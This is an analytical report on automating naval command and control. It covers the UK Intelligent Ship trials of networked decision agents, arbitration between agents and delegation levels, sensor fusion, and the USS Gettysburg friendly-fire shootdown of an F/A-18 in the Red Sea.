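In the scenario, an enemy is blocking a busy strait, represented by a simulated English Channel. The ship goes in ahead of a British carrier group to gather information. The officers plan the entry, make the transit, deal with a submarine and with enemy probes, fight off an air attack and control the damage. The team split the story into episodes of about half an hour because they had found in earlier trials that a fault could spoil a whole phase of the mission.

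*The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes how Dstl compared two arrangements. In the first, each agent advised its own officer, and the officers carried information from one agent to another. In the second, the agents exchanged information directly through ISAIN and gave the officers the result. The team decided not to compare these with a present-day operations room, because its crews have years of practice on mature equipment. The evaluation can therefore show whether connecting the agents helped, but not whether the agents were better than what ships already have.

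The five runs covered two sets of events with the agents networked or separate, which averages barely more than one run per combination. After each episode the officers filled in three questionnaires. NASA's Task Load Index measures six parts of workload, including mental demand and how rushed the person felt. 3DSART asks people to rate their own situation awareness. The third questionnaire produces six separate scores from responses to 19 statements about trust in automation, such as "The system works reliably". The team also kept event logs, screen recordings and video.

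The analysts then used analysis of variance, a statistical test that compares the difference between groups with the scatter inside them. If three officers rated their time pressure at 70, 60 and 50 with separate agents, and at 30, 50 and 40 with networked ones, the averages would differ by 20 points. In the simplest version of the test, the variation between the groups would be six times the variation within them, but with so few ratings the ratio would have to exceed 7.7 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A large benefit can fail the test in a group this small, and a difference that passes may still depend heavily on one officer's ratings.

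### Less pressure, less awareness

The officers felt less rushed when the agents were networked, and perhaps found the work less mentally demanding. Tate and colleagues report both effects mainly in air defence and damage control, where time was shortest. In entry planning, the transit and the probes, networking appeared to lower the officers' situation awareness. Their propensity to trust fell as well.

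Cooke and Tate call all of these effects "potentially significant" and treat them only as indications. They do not publish the ratings or the size of any change. The officers had little time to learn to use the agents, and the suppliers had two weeks to finish connecting the software, fix faults, train the officers and run the trial. Nobody swapped roles, so the analysts could not fully separate the effect of a role from that of the person in it. The officers were experienced and knew a lot about new technology, and younger crews might approach it differently. The simulator also supplied clean data, without the missing reports and faulty sensors found on a real ship.

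Another weakness is that the officers did the networked runs first. They had already practised by the time they used the separate agents, which could explain why their awareness was higher in those later runs. But practice should also have made the later runs feel less rushed, and the officers said they felt more rushed. Practice is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference in time pressure than for the difference in awareness, although tiredness could have raised the pressure in the later runs.

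Apparent effects of networking could also be due to chance, because the questionnaires gave 15 scores to test (six for workload, three for awareness and six for trust). If the scores were independent and networking had no effect, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level would be 54 per cent. The scores overlap, which lowers that figure, but a few scattered effects are still weak evidence.

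Even so, the loss of awareness has a plausible cause. Officers learn why the ship should avoid one channel and where it could turn back by working out the route themselves. If they receive a finished route from several agents, they have to reconstruct that reasoning, and may not do so until something goes wrong. Officers plan hours before an attack, when they have time, so automating planning saves little of the time that matters. The benefit is larger in air defence. The results give a modest reason to network agents for the fast parts of a fight and to keep officers involved in the planning beforehand.

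Of the six trust scores, only propensity to trust appeared to fall. It comes from three statements about automation in general: that one should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems, that one trusts a system more than one mistrusts it, and that automated systems generally work well. A fall suggests that an hour or two with networked agents made the officers warier of automation, but it does not show that they trusted the agents too little, since wariness may be a sensible reaction to immature software.

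Voice communication generally fell when the agents were networked, though by different amounts in different episodes. A quieter operations room could be an improvement, since crowded voice circuits aboard the Vincennes made it difficult to pass on information. But in the first two evaluations of phase 2, officers had been talking partly to check that the software was doing what they had asked, because many automatic processes gave no confirmation. CGI built a display to show the traffic between agents, but the laboratory's servers could not run it alongside the agents in the final evaluation. The officers therefore never had it during the runs and could not hear or see most of what the agents passed to each other.

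The separate arrangement also had an advantage that the questionnaires could not measure. An officer who reads a position from one agent and enters it into another may notice that it is wrong. When the agents exchange positions directly, an error passes unnoticed unless the engineers have written a check for it.

Dstl's team also tested how easily an enemy could predict the ship. Blue Mirror, a version of the enemy-prediction agent, tried to forecast the ship's changes of course from what an opponent could observe. Tate and colleagues report that it was right between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on how precise the forecast had to be. Following the collision rules makes a ship fairly predictable, and merchant ships rely on that. In a fight, a captain might prefer a course that neither the rules nor the software would choose.

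### Safe passage against a clear shot

Agents with different jobs sometimes recommend incompatible actions. The project used the term "arbitration" for resolving these conflicts. In phase 2, CIAO arbitrated between SYCOIEA and TACNAV, and a screen called IRIS showed the officer the result. An arbitrator has to put the options on a common scale, rank them and explain the ranking.

The following conflict is invented. The ship is heading north at 18 knots. A cargo ship is 1.2 nautical miles ahead and 0.3 to the left, heading south at 12 knots. A missile is coming from 10 degrees to the right of the bow, but the superstructure blocks the recommended weapon from firing within 30 degrees of the bow. The ship turns at 2 degrees a second and can bring the missile into the firing arc by turning 20 degrees left or 40 degrees right.

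| Option | Weapon clear after | Passes cargo ship at | Chance of missile hit | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | Never | 560 m | 30% | Negligible |
| 20° left | 10 seconds | 80 m | 9% | 10% |
| 40° right | 20 seconds | 1,420 m | 12% | Negligible |

The passing distances are calculated from the two ships' courses and speeds, ignoring the time spent turning. The percentages are assumptions. The weapon agent rates the left turn highest because it gives the earliest shot. The navigation agent rates the right turn highest because it leaves the most room and the collision rules require ships meeting head-on to turn right.

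An arbitrator could multiply each risk by the damage it would cause. If a missile hit counts as 10 and a collision as 6, the right turn is best, with an expected damage of 1.2, against 1.5 for the left turn and 3.0 for holding course. The left turn is best if a collision counts as less than 3. At 2, for example, its expected damage is 1.1. As in weapon assignment, a person has to decide how much a collision counts relative to a missile hit. Neither agent contains that value, because each deals with only one of the two risks.

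If shallow water ruled out the right turn, the same calculation, with a collision counted as 6, would favour turning left across the cargo ship's path. An arbitrator with a fixed rule against passing within 500 metres of a merchant ship would instead hold course, leaving a 30 per cent chance of a hit. Both programs would be working correctly, but the outcomes would be very different, and the captain would be responsible for either one.

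Neither program has ranked a fourth option, which is to turn left, fire and then swing back to the right. An experienced officer might choose it because a subsonic missile would arrive within 90 seconds, while the ships would be closest about two and a half minutes after the left turn. An arbitrator that ranks three fixed courses cannot find this option, so its designers would have to let agents propose sequences of actions and leave the officer free to reject the whole list.

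Phase 2 tested arbitration only lightly. Apart from navigation, most kinds of work had only one agent, so agents rarely made competing recommendations. The system also had no single source for the mission's priorities, and some agents inferred them from the captain's general aim, so two agents could disagree even when they had the same information about the threat.

*Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, a 2024 paper by the same two Dstl scientists, Tate and Cooke, describes the layered arbitrators that the team proposed for phase 3. One arbitrator might choose between two navigation agents, and a higher one would then rank the remaining options against the available power and the needs of the weapons. The team considered rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning and Bayesian methods, which update a probability as evidence arrives. It matched these methods to decisions according to speed,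 complexity and how much explanation an officer needs. Layers keep each comparison manageable, but they can hide alternatives. If the lower arbitrator discards a course because it is slightly less safe, the higher one cannot choose it, even if it is the only course with a clear shot.

### Moving between delegation levels

In *Intelligent Ship Phase 3* (2023), a set of answers to potential suppliers, Dstl's staff said that much of the first two phases had been "designed by accident and opportunity". The agents were whichever ones had won the competition, and the officers kept their existing roles and used screens that each supplier had designed separately. For the next phase, DASA, the ministry's fund for outside inventors, offered £1.7 million in *The Intelligent Ship* (2023) to one team that would design the people's jobs and the software together. It told bidders that they need not copy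 existing operations-room processes, roles or ranks.

Two members of the resulting team, Decision Lab and DIEM Analytics, developed a framework for deciding how much to delegate to software. It has three broad categories: decision support, in which the software advises; augmentation, in which people and software share the decision; and full automation. The choice depends on the time available, the risk and the complexity of the decision. The team searched a complex air-defence scenario for "hot spots", moments when speed or complexity would strain the whole system, and placed each one on these scales.

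The framework suits clear cases, such as a supersonic missile flying just above an empty sea or a slow aircraft that has strayed from its airway. It gives less guidance for a fast aircraft that ignores warnings near an airway, because the lack of time favours automation while the risk of killing passengers favours a human decision. Flight 655 was such a case. Rating these cases on the framework's scales in advance helps a navy identify where it needs a policy, but does not determine what that policy should be.

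The level would change during a fight as the threat and the officers' workload changed. Tate and Cooke compare this with driver-assistance systems in cars, where drivers must always know what they are responsible for and follow the traffic well enough to take over. They want a clear policy on how levels change. They also suggest that officers may need to take manual control in peacetime, even when the software could do the work, to keep up their skills and learn where the software fails. This would make peacetime work slower but keep the crew able to intervene in a fight.

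The team also proposed a manager for the combined team of people and agents, which might itself work as a kind of teammate. Tate and Cooke list its possible functions:

- distributing tasks between people and agents
- helping people keep awareness and control of what the agents do
- coordinating timing, resources and priorities
- supporting people and agents in working out what is happening
- adapting the team to new circumstances
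- applying ethical and policy limits
- helping people to match their trust to the evidence

Some of these would fix problems officers had in phase 2. For example, officers could not tell whether an agent had failed to find a course of action or was still calculating, and a manager could show them. Distributing tasks is more sensitive, because software that can move identification from an officer to an agent sets the level of delegation, which gives it more power than any agent beneath it. The Dutch working agreements dealt with this by letting the officer set the limits beforehand. Dstl's proposal provides for such limits under its ethical and policy functions, but does not specify who would enter them or who could override the manager in action.

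### The air-defence team without its lower layers

In phase 2, Tate and colleagues treated the agents as standing in for two layers of today's operations room: the operators who compile the picture, and the supervisors who check and pass on their work. The officers at the top remained. Phase 3 went further and derived its team from the functions of air defence, without starting from the Royal Navy's existing posts. Together, the two phases point to these changes:

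| Work | Today | With networked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the air picture | Dedicated operators | The post can disappear, because an agent does the work directly |
| Checking reports and passing them up | Supervisors and controllers | Much of the work merges into the network |
| Fitting weapons, course and power together | Several officers, by voice | Agents exchange data and an arbitrator ranks the options for an officer |
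| Sharing out tasks | Senior officers | A new software manager takes part |
| Overseeing the agents | No separate post | A new human job, perhaps for different recruits |

The change in the last row could affect a navy for decades. Air-warfare officers now learn the job partly by supervising people who compile the picture, and many of those people go on to supervise others. If agents take over the lower posts, future officers will need another way to learn to recognize a bad track. Tate and Cooke warn that new roles could affect recruitment and retention, and recommend training people and agents together so that each adapts to the other. Their paper describes the phase 3 design but gives no measurements of how well officers performed with it.

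The same posts are the ship's reserve when the software fails. Today's systems generally have a manual mode for breakdowns or damage. Tate and Cooke expect that manual control may not be possible in future, because it would cost too much in such a complex system or because too few people would be aboard. Suppose an air attack knocks out the agents while 40 tracks are on the screen, and a trained operator needs 15 seconds to assess each one. Five operators could rebuild the picture in two minutes. One trained officer would need ten minutes, and an officer who had never done the job might need much longer.

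Without a manual mode, a navy would have to rely on duplicate computers, simpler backup programs or other ships. Tate and Cooke say that this would require new approaches to safety, recovery and security, and change how the navy thinks about a ship's survival in battle. They add that rule-based control or human intervention may remain good enough for many tasks, and cost less. Keeping a modest rule-based system that a small crew can run would be a sensible precaution, provided that the crew practises with it. In a July 2026 article on CIMSEC's *Future Tech* page, John Babick similarly asked whether losing the AI in a major fight would expose a weakness that an American destroyer's crew had never trained for.

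### Work since phase 3

Phase 3 was due to run to the end of 2024, according to Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2*. Dstl has since worked on two of the problems the project left open, one of which was its reliance on clean data. In May 2025 it announced a large trial that collected data on land, at sea and in the air to train future systems (*Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air*).

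The other was willingness to delegate. British and American researchers tested this with military medics in October 2025, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The medics reviewed software's decisions about which casualties to treat first and said whether they would delegate to that "medic". The software either shared their priorities or did not, and they learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The design could help navies learn whether people delegate to software because it decides well or merely because it agrees with them, but only if researchers also measure the quality of the decisions. The announcement contained no results.

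Plans for the ship that phase 3 was meant for have become less certain. DASA expected the findings to inform the Future Air Dominance System, which Naval News linked to a planned Type 83 destroyer. By August 2026, Gough (2026), in *The Bridge to the Hybrid Navy*, understood from remarks by the head of the Royal Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, that the replacement for today's Type 45 destroyers would not be another destroyer. Gough described a distributed model of air defence instead. If sensors and weapons are on different vessels, an arbitrator has to compare recommendations from agents that may have different data and an unreliable link between them. The officer in charge might also be on another ship, approving a shot based on a picture that no one aboard the firing vessel had compiled. Tate and Cooke had already noted that dispersed decision-making would need more attention to network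 capacity and more processing on each vessel.

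## Shared sensors and the Gettysburg shootdown

An officer who approves a shot based on another vessel's data relies on a shared picture, a single set of tracks that several ships and aircraft build together. A shared picture lets a crew see past its own horizon, but it can also spread one unit's mistake to the others. On 22 December 2024, while defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the group's own F/A-18 fighters and narrowly missed another. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for missiles, even though the jets had several ways to identify themselves.

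### One picture from several ships

Suppose two ships each report an aircraft, and the software must work out whether there is one aircraft or two. It adjusts both reports to the same moment and the same map grid, then compares the distance between them with the errors it expects. If each ship's errors are independent and equal in every direction, the comparison is

D² = (Δx² + Δy²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

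where Δx and Δy are the differences east and north, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two ships. With errors of 300 and 400 metres, and reports that lie 600 metres apart east to west and 400 metres north to south, D² is about 2.1. Two reports of the same aircraft give a value below 6.0 about 95 times in 100, so these two probably match.

Small errors can make the comparison fail. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 1,250 metres in five seconds. If one report is five seconds old and the software doesn't correct for that, D² rises to 6.25 even when both radars are otherwise perfect, and the software shows two aircraft where there is one. A compass error of one degree moves a contact 50 km away by almost 900 metres. When two aircraft fly close together, the software can make the opposite mistake and merge them, or it can swap their tracks. A swap can be worse than a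 duplicate, because a friendly aircraft may end up with the other one's identity.

Once the software has matched two reports, it averages their positions, giving more weight to the more accurate report. In this example the better report gets 64 per cent of the weight, and the typical error falls to 240 metres, less than either ship's own. The gain is much larger if the ships view the aircraft from different directions, because a radar measures distance better than bearing. At 50 km, a radar might be accurate to 20 metres in distance but only 260 metres sideways. A second ship viewing the aircraft at a right angle to the first measures precisely in the direction where the first is weak, so together they can place the aircraft to within about 20 metres in both directions.

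If one ship has recorded an aircraft as friendly and another as hostile, software can't resolve the conflict by averaging the two identities. Engineers can rank the types of evidence, so that a coded electronic reply overrides a guess from speed and height, or they can have the software calculate a probability from all the evidence. A learned model might calculate that probability better than a written formula when there are many weak cues. Both the ranking and the calculation have to account for where each piece of evidence came from.

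### Data links and Cooperative Engagement Capability

Each ship processes its own radar returns into tracks before sharing them over a tactical data link such as Link 16, which the United States and its allies use. Normally only the unit with the best data on an object reports it to the rest. Aircraft also use Link 16 to broadcast their own position and identity, in messages called PPLI (precise participant location and identification). These reports are good enough for warning and coordinating with other units, but usually too infrequent and imprecise to guide a missile.

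Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a US Navy system from the 1990s, shares the sensor measurements themselves. Each ship runs the same software on all the measurements and so produces nearly the same tracks, which are precise enough to fire on. In a 1996 test in Hawaii, a cruiser used a radar on a mountain to shoot down drones that were beyond its own radar horizon.

Sharing sensor data can relieve the time pressure that pushes navies towards automatic firing. Against a missile five metres above the sea, a radar plane at 7,500 metres has a horizon of about 366 km, compared with 28 km for the ship's own radar. A subsonic missile takes 20 minutes to cover the longer distance and 90 seconds to cover the shorter one. Radars won't always detect so small a missile at that range, but even a few extra minutes would give an officer time to ask questions.

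The drawback of CEC is that a captain can fire at an object that nobody aboard can independently check, whereas a captain with only a data link mostly fires at contacts that the ship's own radar is tracking. CEC can also locate an aircraft to within a few metres without identifying whose it is.

### What a second sensor is worth

If 2 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, a classifier that correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly labels 1 per cent of harmless ones as hostile will produce about ten false alarms and two correct detections. As in the STARTLE example, false alarms outnumber real threats, so a hostile label is right only about 17 per cent of the time.

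| Evidence for "hostile" | Real threats labelled | False alarms | Chance the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1.98 | 9.98 | 17% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 1.96 | 0.10 | 95% |
| One sensor, and its own report relayed back | 1.98 | 9.98 | 17% |
| Second sensor repeats half the first one's false alarms | 1.96 | 4.99 | 28% |

An independent second sensor of equal quality greatly reduces false alarms because both sensors must misclassify the same harmless track, which happens for one harmless track in 10,000. Requiring both to agree raises the chance of missing a real threat only modestly, from 1 to 2 per cent. If the second sensor classes the track as harmless, the probability of a threat falls back to its initial 0.2 per cent.

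A relayed report adds no new evidence. Suppose one ship labels a track hostile and shares the label over the data link, and another ship sends it back under a different track number. If the first ship's software treats this as new evidence, it will calculate a 95 per cent probability that the track is hostile when the correct figure is still 17 per cent. Engineers try to prevent this by recording the origin of each report. People make the same mistake with spoken reports, because nobody records where they came from. This may have happened aboard the Vincennes with the false report of a descent.

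Partial dependence is harder to notice. In the last row of the table, the second sensor has its own antenna and operator, but whatever misled the first sensor misleads it half the time. Two ships that run the same trained model could easily have this problem, because copies of a model share its weaknesses even when their data comes from different radars.

### The night of the shootdown

The US Navy released its investigation report on 4 December 2025. It is 152 pages long, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes the public version as heavily redacted. The times below are in GMT, three hours behind local time.

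The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Around 5 pm on 21 December, only three days after the Gettysburg had rejoined the group in the Red Sea, the carrier launched strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The cruiser's crew had not helped plan the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the strike or how the aircraft would return.

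Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and that the carrier group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and attack drones. Commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to express concern.

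Link 16 was down from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm. Later, as the last aircraft headed back to the carrier, a new watch took over in the cruiser's operations room. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. Some of the watch believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Then two Super Hornets appeared on the watch's screens as unknown contacts, and the watch took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

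Between 11.25 and 11.26 pm the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two Super Hornets. The crew of the leading jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the launch and at first assumed the target was a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, and rescuers recovered both men from the water. The pilot of the other jet tried to outrun the missile aimed at him and saw its motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind his jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

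### What the team could have known

Several kinds of information could have shown that the jets were friendly. TWZ, The Aviationist and Air Force Times report what happened to each:

| Source of identity | State that night |
|---|---|
| IFF, the electronic challenge and reply | Intermittent faults, including stale replies and replies that did not match CEC tracks |
| Link 16 | Repeated losses in the preceding hours and days |
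| The ship's own radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the engagement |
| E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | Radar problems |
| The flight plan | Poorly understood aboard the cruiser |
| Voice radio | Ceasefire calls that the team ignored or did not hear |

The new watch did not know that the IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment was faulty. The fault made a missing reply weaker evidence that a contact was a missile. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten of the unknown contacts approaching the ship is a missile, that missiles never reply, and that a friendly jet's reply reaches the screen 99 times in 100. A contact without a reply then has a 92 per cent probability of being a missile. If the equipment displays only half of the friendly replies, the probability is 18 per cent. A crew unaware of the fault could therefore reason sensibly from a blank screen and still be badly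 wrong.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy released its report and did not name his sources. By his account, one operator received a valid coded reply from the jet. The ship then cut its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, someone identified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the aircraft from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act.

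Eyer also blames Aegis's identification software. He writes that it held up coded IFF replies, PPLI messages from Link 16 and reports of radar emissions, and that the Navy had not told the crew about the faults. If he is right, three sources that looked independent all depended on the same program. An officer who saw no friendly sign from any of them might have mistaken one fault for three pieces of evidence. The investigators' published findings support part of this. They list deficiencies in the cruiser's IFF and its Link 16 position messages, and a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. Nobody has publicly confirmed what Eyer says about the individual operators.

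He describes one safeguard that should have worked without anyone's attention. The ship automatically challenges a target before firing, and the missile system will not launch if it receives a valid reply. The software can therefore veto the crew, the reverse of the usual arrangement, but only if a reply arrives. Engineers could instead make the system block launches whenever the IFF equipment is faulty. That would have protected the jets, but it would also have left the ship defenceless against a real missile that night. When the crew has time, a more sensible compromise would be to warn them that the equipment is unreliable and require one further check.

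Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets to be friendly.

### Who decided and who could have stopped it

The captain of the Gettysburg decided to fire. He did not need his superiors' approval, because a US carrier group works by "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts and the admiral, or the officer standing watch for the admiral, can overrule him. This is in effect the "act unless a human vetoes" level of delegation, with people in both roles.

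The veto did not work. At 11.25 pm the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. Somebody then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who represented the admiral, gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about one minute. The investigators found that the admiral should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

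The investigators still put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that he had low situational awareness, which his team could not help him regain. Breaking Defense reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members insisting that a mistake be corrected.

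The cruiser had trained little with the carrier group, operating with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days because it lacked a supply ship to refuel the group. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

The Aviationist also reports that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the faults it lists. The Navy's spending suggests the equipment mattered. Officials said the Navy had put more than $55 million into correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident and had started 15 training initiatives.

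It is less clear what happened to the people involved. Hodges left his command in January 2025. Air Force Times describes him as relieved of his post, but The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the public report does not establish whether the Navy removed him for cause. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes a senior official who described the possible measures, from making someone requalify as a watchstander to proceedings under military law, but declined to publish the results. Eyer thinks the Navy's habit of holding one captain responsible lets it avoid questions about training and software. The investigation did criticize more than the captain, but its redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how far anyone above him was held accountable.

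### The Hessen and the American drone

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, on a European mission to protect shipping in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Ubirata Online. German officials said the crew could not identify the drone and had asked allied forces in the area about it, but none had claimed it.

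As on the Gettysburg, people decided to fire, and they took the absence of a friendly report as a sign of danger. But the carrier group's network contained information that the jets were friendly, which the cruiser's team either did not receive or did not act on. In the Hessen's case, the allies do not seem to have reported that the drone was friendly. Better fusion software might help with the first problem but not the second, because it cannot combine a report that nobody has sent. No safeguard protected the drone, which survived because the equipment meant to destroy it broke down.

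### What a learned classifier could have changed

Neither incident is known to have involved machine learning. The published accounts describe conventional software, faulty equipment and human decisions. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that the Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service, with far better networking and sensor fusion than the Vincennes had in 1988.

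A learned classifier could have used cues that the crew overlooked. In an article in The New York Sun (2025), Ward Carroll, a retired Navy commander, said the jets were flying in a line at 250 knots and 1,200 feet, about five miles apart. He spoke before the investigation came out, so these figures are unofficial. If they are right, the jets were flying at less than half the speed of a typical subsonic anti-ship missile and far higher than a sea-skimming one. A model trained on recordings of carrier landings would probably have recognised the pattern, and might have linked the jets to the friendly tracks that the ship held before it reduced its radar coverage.

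Much of this does not need machine learning. A written rule could flag any supposed cruise missile that flies at 250 knots. But many attack drones fly even more slowly, and a model that combines speed, height, route and emissions might handle them better than a rule.

The training data could also have made such a model repeat the crew's mistake. In ordinary recordings, nearly every friendly jet answers the electronic challenge, so a model trained on them would learn to treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy. It would then fail on the night the equipment was faulty. Engineers can reduce this risk by deleting replies from some of the training examples, which forces the model to rely on other cues as well, but they have to anticipate the fault.

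No classifier could have used messages stuck in another program, brought the cruiser's crew into the planning, told the new watch about the IFF fault or made the team respond to a voice on a crowded circuit. A correct label would have been one more sign that the jets were friendly, for a team that had already missed several. The investigators thought that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology, so a confident wrong label could have made things worse.

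A simpler program that only counts aircraft might have helped more. The carrier's staff know how many aircraft are in the air. If 20 are flying and the cruiser's screens show replies from only 8, the most likely explanation is a fault aboard the cruiser, and software can raise an alarm based on that difference alone. Such an alarm would have given people in the operations room reason to doubt their most dangerous belief, that the identification equipment was working.

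### From the captain to the force commander

Sharing sensors makes it natural to share weapons too. Suppose three ships are within range of three incoming missiles, and each captain fires two interceptors at each missile. The group uses 18 interceptors, when six would have been enough to fire the standard two at each. The ships can avoid this waste only if one person or program assigns the shots for all of them. It may also be better for a neighbouring ship to defend the one under attack, for example if the neighbour has forty interceptors left and the ship under attack has four.

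The US Navy's planned Integrated Combat System would replace the separate software of Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System with a common set of programs, so that a commander could eventually use the sensors and weapons of several ships as one combat system. The weapon assignment calculation would then cover the whole force, and the force commander would have to set the values it uses. A captain might receive an order to fire at a track that the ship's own radar cannot detect, with a few seconds to object. The captain would still formally command the ship, but in practice could at most veto such orders.

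Project Overmatch, which the Navy started in 2020, aims to move data between ships, aircraft and headquarters over whichever link is working. It can change who makes decisions without making any itself, because a commander who receives a detailed picture within seconds can give orders that previously only a ship's captain could sensibly give.

Maritime Operations Centers are the headquarters, mostly ashore, from which fleet commanders direct their forces. Their staffs handle far more information than a ship's crew, including satellite images and the positions that merchant ships broadcast. Learned models are good at sorting this information. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, a joint headquarters, said in February 2024 that such software had helped its staff find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, with people checking the results. The command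 also experimented with software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, but this software often did worse than people.

These programs would probably move some decisions off the ship more than others. In a planned strike, a staff ashore can choose the target, the ship and the weapon hours ahead, so the captain may have little left to decide except whether the launch is safe. The crew or an automatic mode aboard will still handle defence against a missile that has just come over the horizon, because there is no time to consult anyone. The contested cases lie between these two, such as an unidentified aircraft 200 km away that three ships can see and any of them could shoot down.

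In the Gettysburg shootdown, a member of the admiral's staff saw that the contact was friendly while the cruiser's team did not, which favours giving the wider command more say in identifying contacts. But the staff then took almost five minutes to act, and a subsonic missile covers about 90 km in that time. Requiring a force commander to approve each shot could therefore leave a ship undefended, and a commander with only a veto may use it too late.

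Giving all ships one shared identity for each contact also removes second opinions. If the Vincennes and the frigate Sides had shared a fused identity for Flight 655 in 1988, the Sides would have seen the same hostile label, and its captain would have had less reason to judge the aircraft harmless. If weapons had also been assigned across the whole force, several ships might have received orders to fire. Designers can limit this danger by keeping each ship's own assessment next to the shared one and alerting officers when the two differ. The Dutch researchers did this with a single officer's assessment and the software's.

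Public sources show only roughly how far the three efforts had come by October 2026. The Integrated Combat System still appears to be in development, and the Navy has yet to finish testing the newest Aegis generation, so American ships will probably run separate systems for years. The Navy tested Project Overmatch with the USS Carl Vinson carrier group in 2023 but has kept most of the details secret, including how well the network works under jamming. In 2024 Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then head of the Navy, set a target of certifying all the Maritime Operations Centers by 2027, starting with the Pacific Fleet's. That target covers the readiness of the headquarters and their staffs, and does not require them to use AI or give them authority over a captain's decision to fire in self-defence.

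## Combat data fed back into ships' software

The Navy's spending on Aegis after the Gettysburg shootdown continued earlier work. The Navy had been changing the software in response to combat in the Red Sea since at least March 2024. People made those changes by studying recordings and rewriting programs. The Navy now also wants a learning loop, in which it would collect operational data, use them to retrain a model and send the updated model to ships.

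### What the Navy learned in the Red Sea

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics for the surface fleet, then set up a round-the-clock watch to help ships in the area. Its commander, Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, described the work in an interview for *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024). After each engagement, ships and aircraft sent a "storyboard" of events from their perspective, along with data from their radars, other sensors and combat systems. Specialists in Dahlgren, Virginia, reviewed this material with Navy engineers, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin. As attacks became less frequent, the group moved to weekly meetings with ships' crews and fleet commanders.

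Ships at sea first got advice on tactics, new enemy behaviour and better system settings, which crews can act on without new software. Marks did not list the settings, which may have included radar modes or doctrine statements. Trainers also added the new tactics and realistic attacks to exercises for ships about to deploy, including the USS Abraham Lincoln carrier group.

Meanwhile, the Navy and Lockheed Martin looked for fixes to Aegis itself. The Lincoln group tested some changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Marks would not describe the changes, for security reasons, but he said they had brought "a significant increase in capability" and that some ships now had updates that helped against drones. Outsiders cannot check these claims. He also said existing tactics were solid and any changes to them were "in the margins".

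The Navy could move quickly because its Aegis Speed to Capability process lets it field small changes without waiting for the next major version. Some ships already had the new software when Eckstein's article appeared, five months after the Carney's first engagement. At least some changes therefore took less than five months, whereas testing a whole Aegis baseline takes years.

Marks did not describe anyone retraining a model on these recordings, which would make an update harder to check. If an engineer found that the software discarded slow drones and lowered a speed threshold from 100 knots to 40, a colleague could read that change and work out which birds and helicopters would now appear on the screen. Nobody can read a retrained neural network that way, so the team would have to test for side effects.

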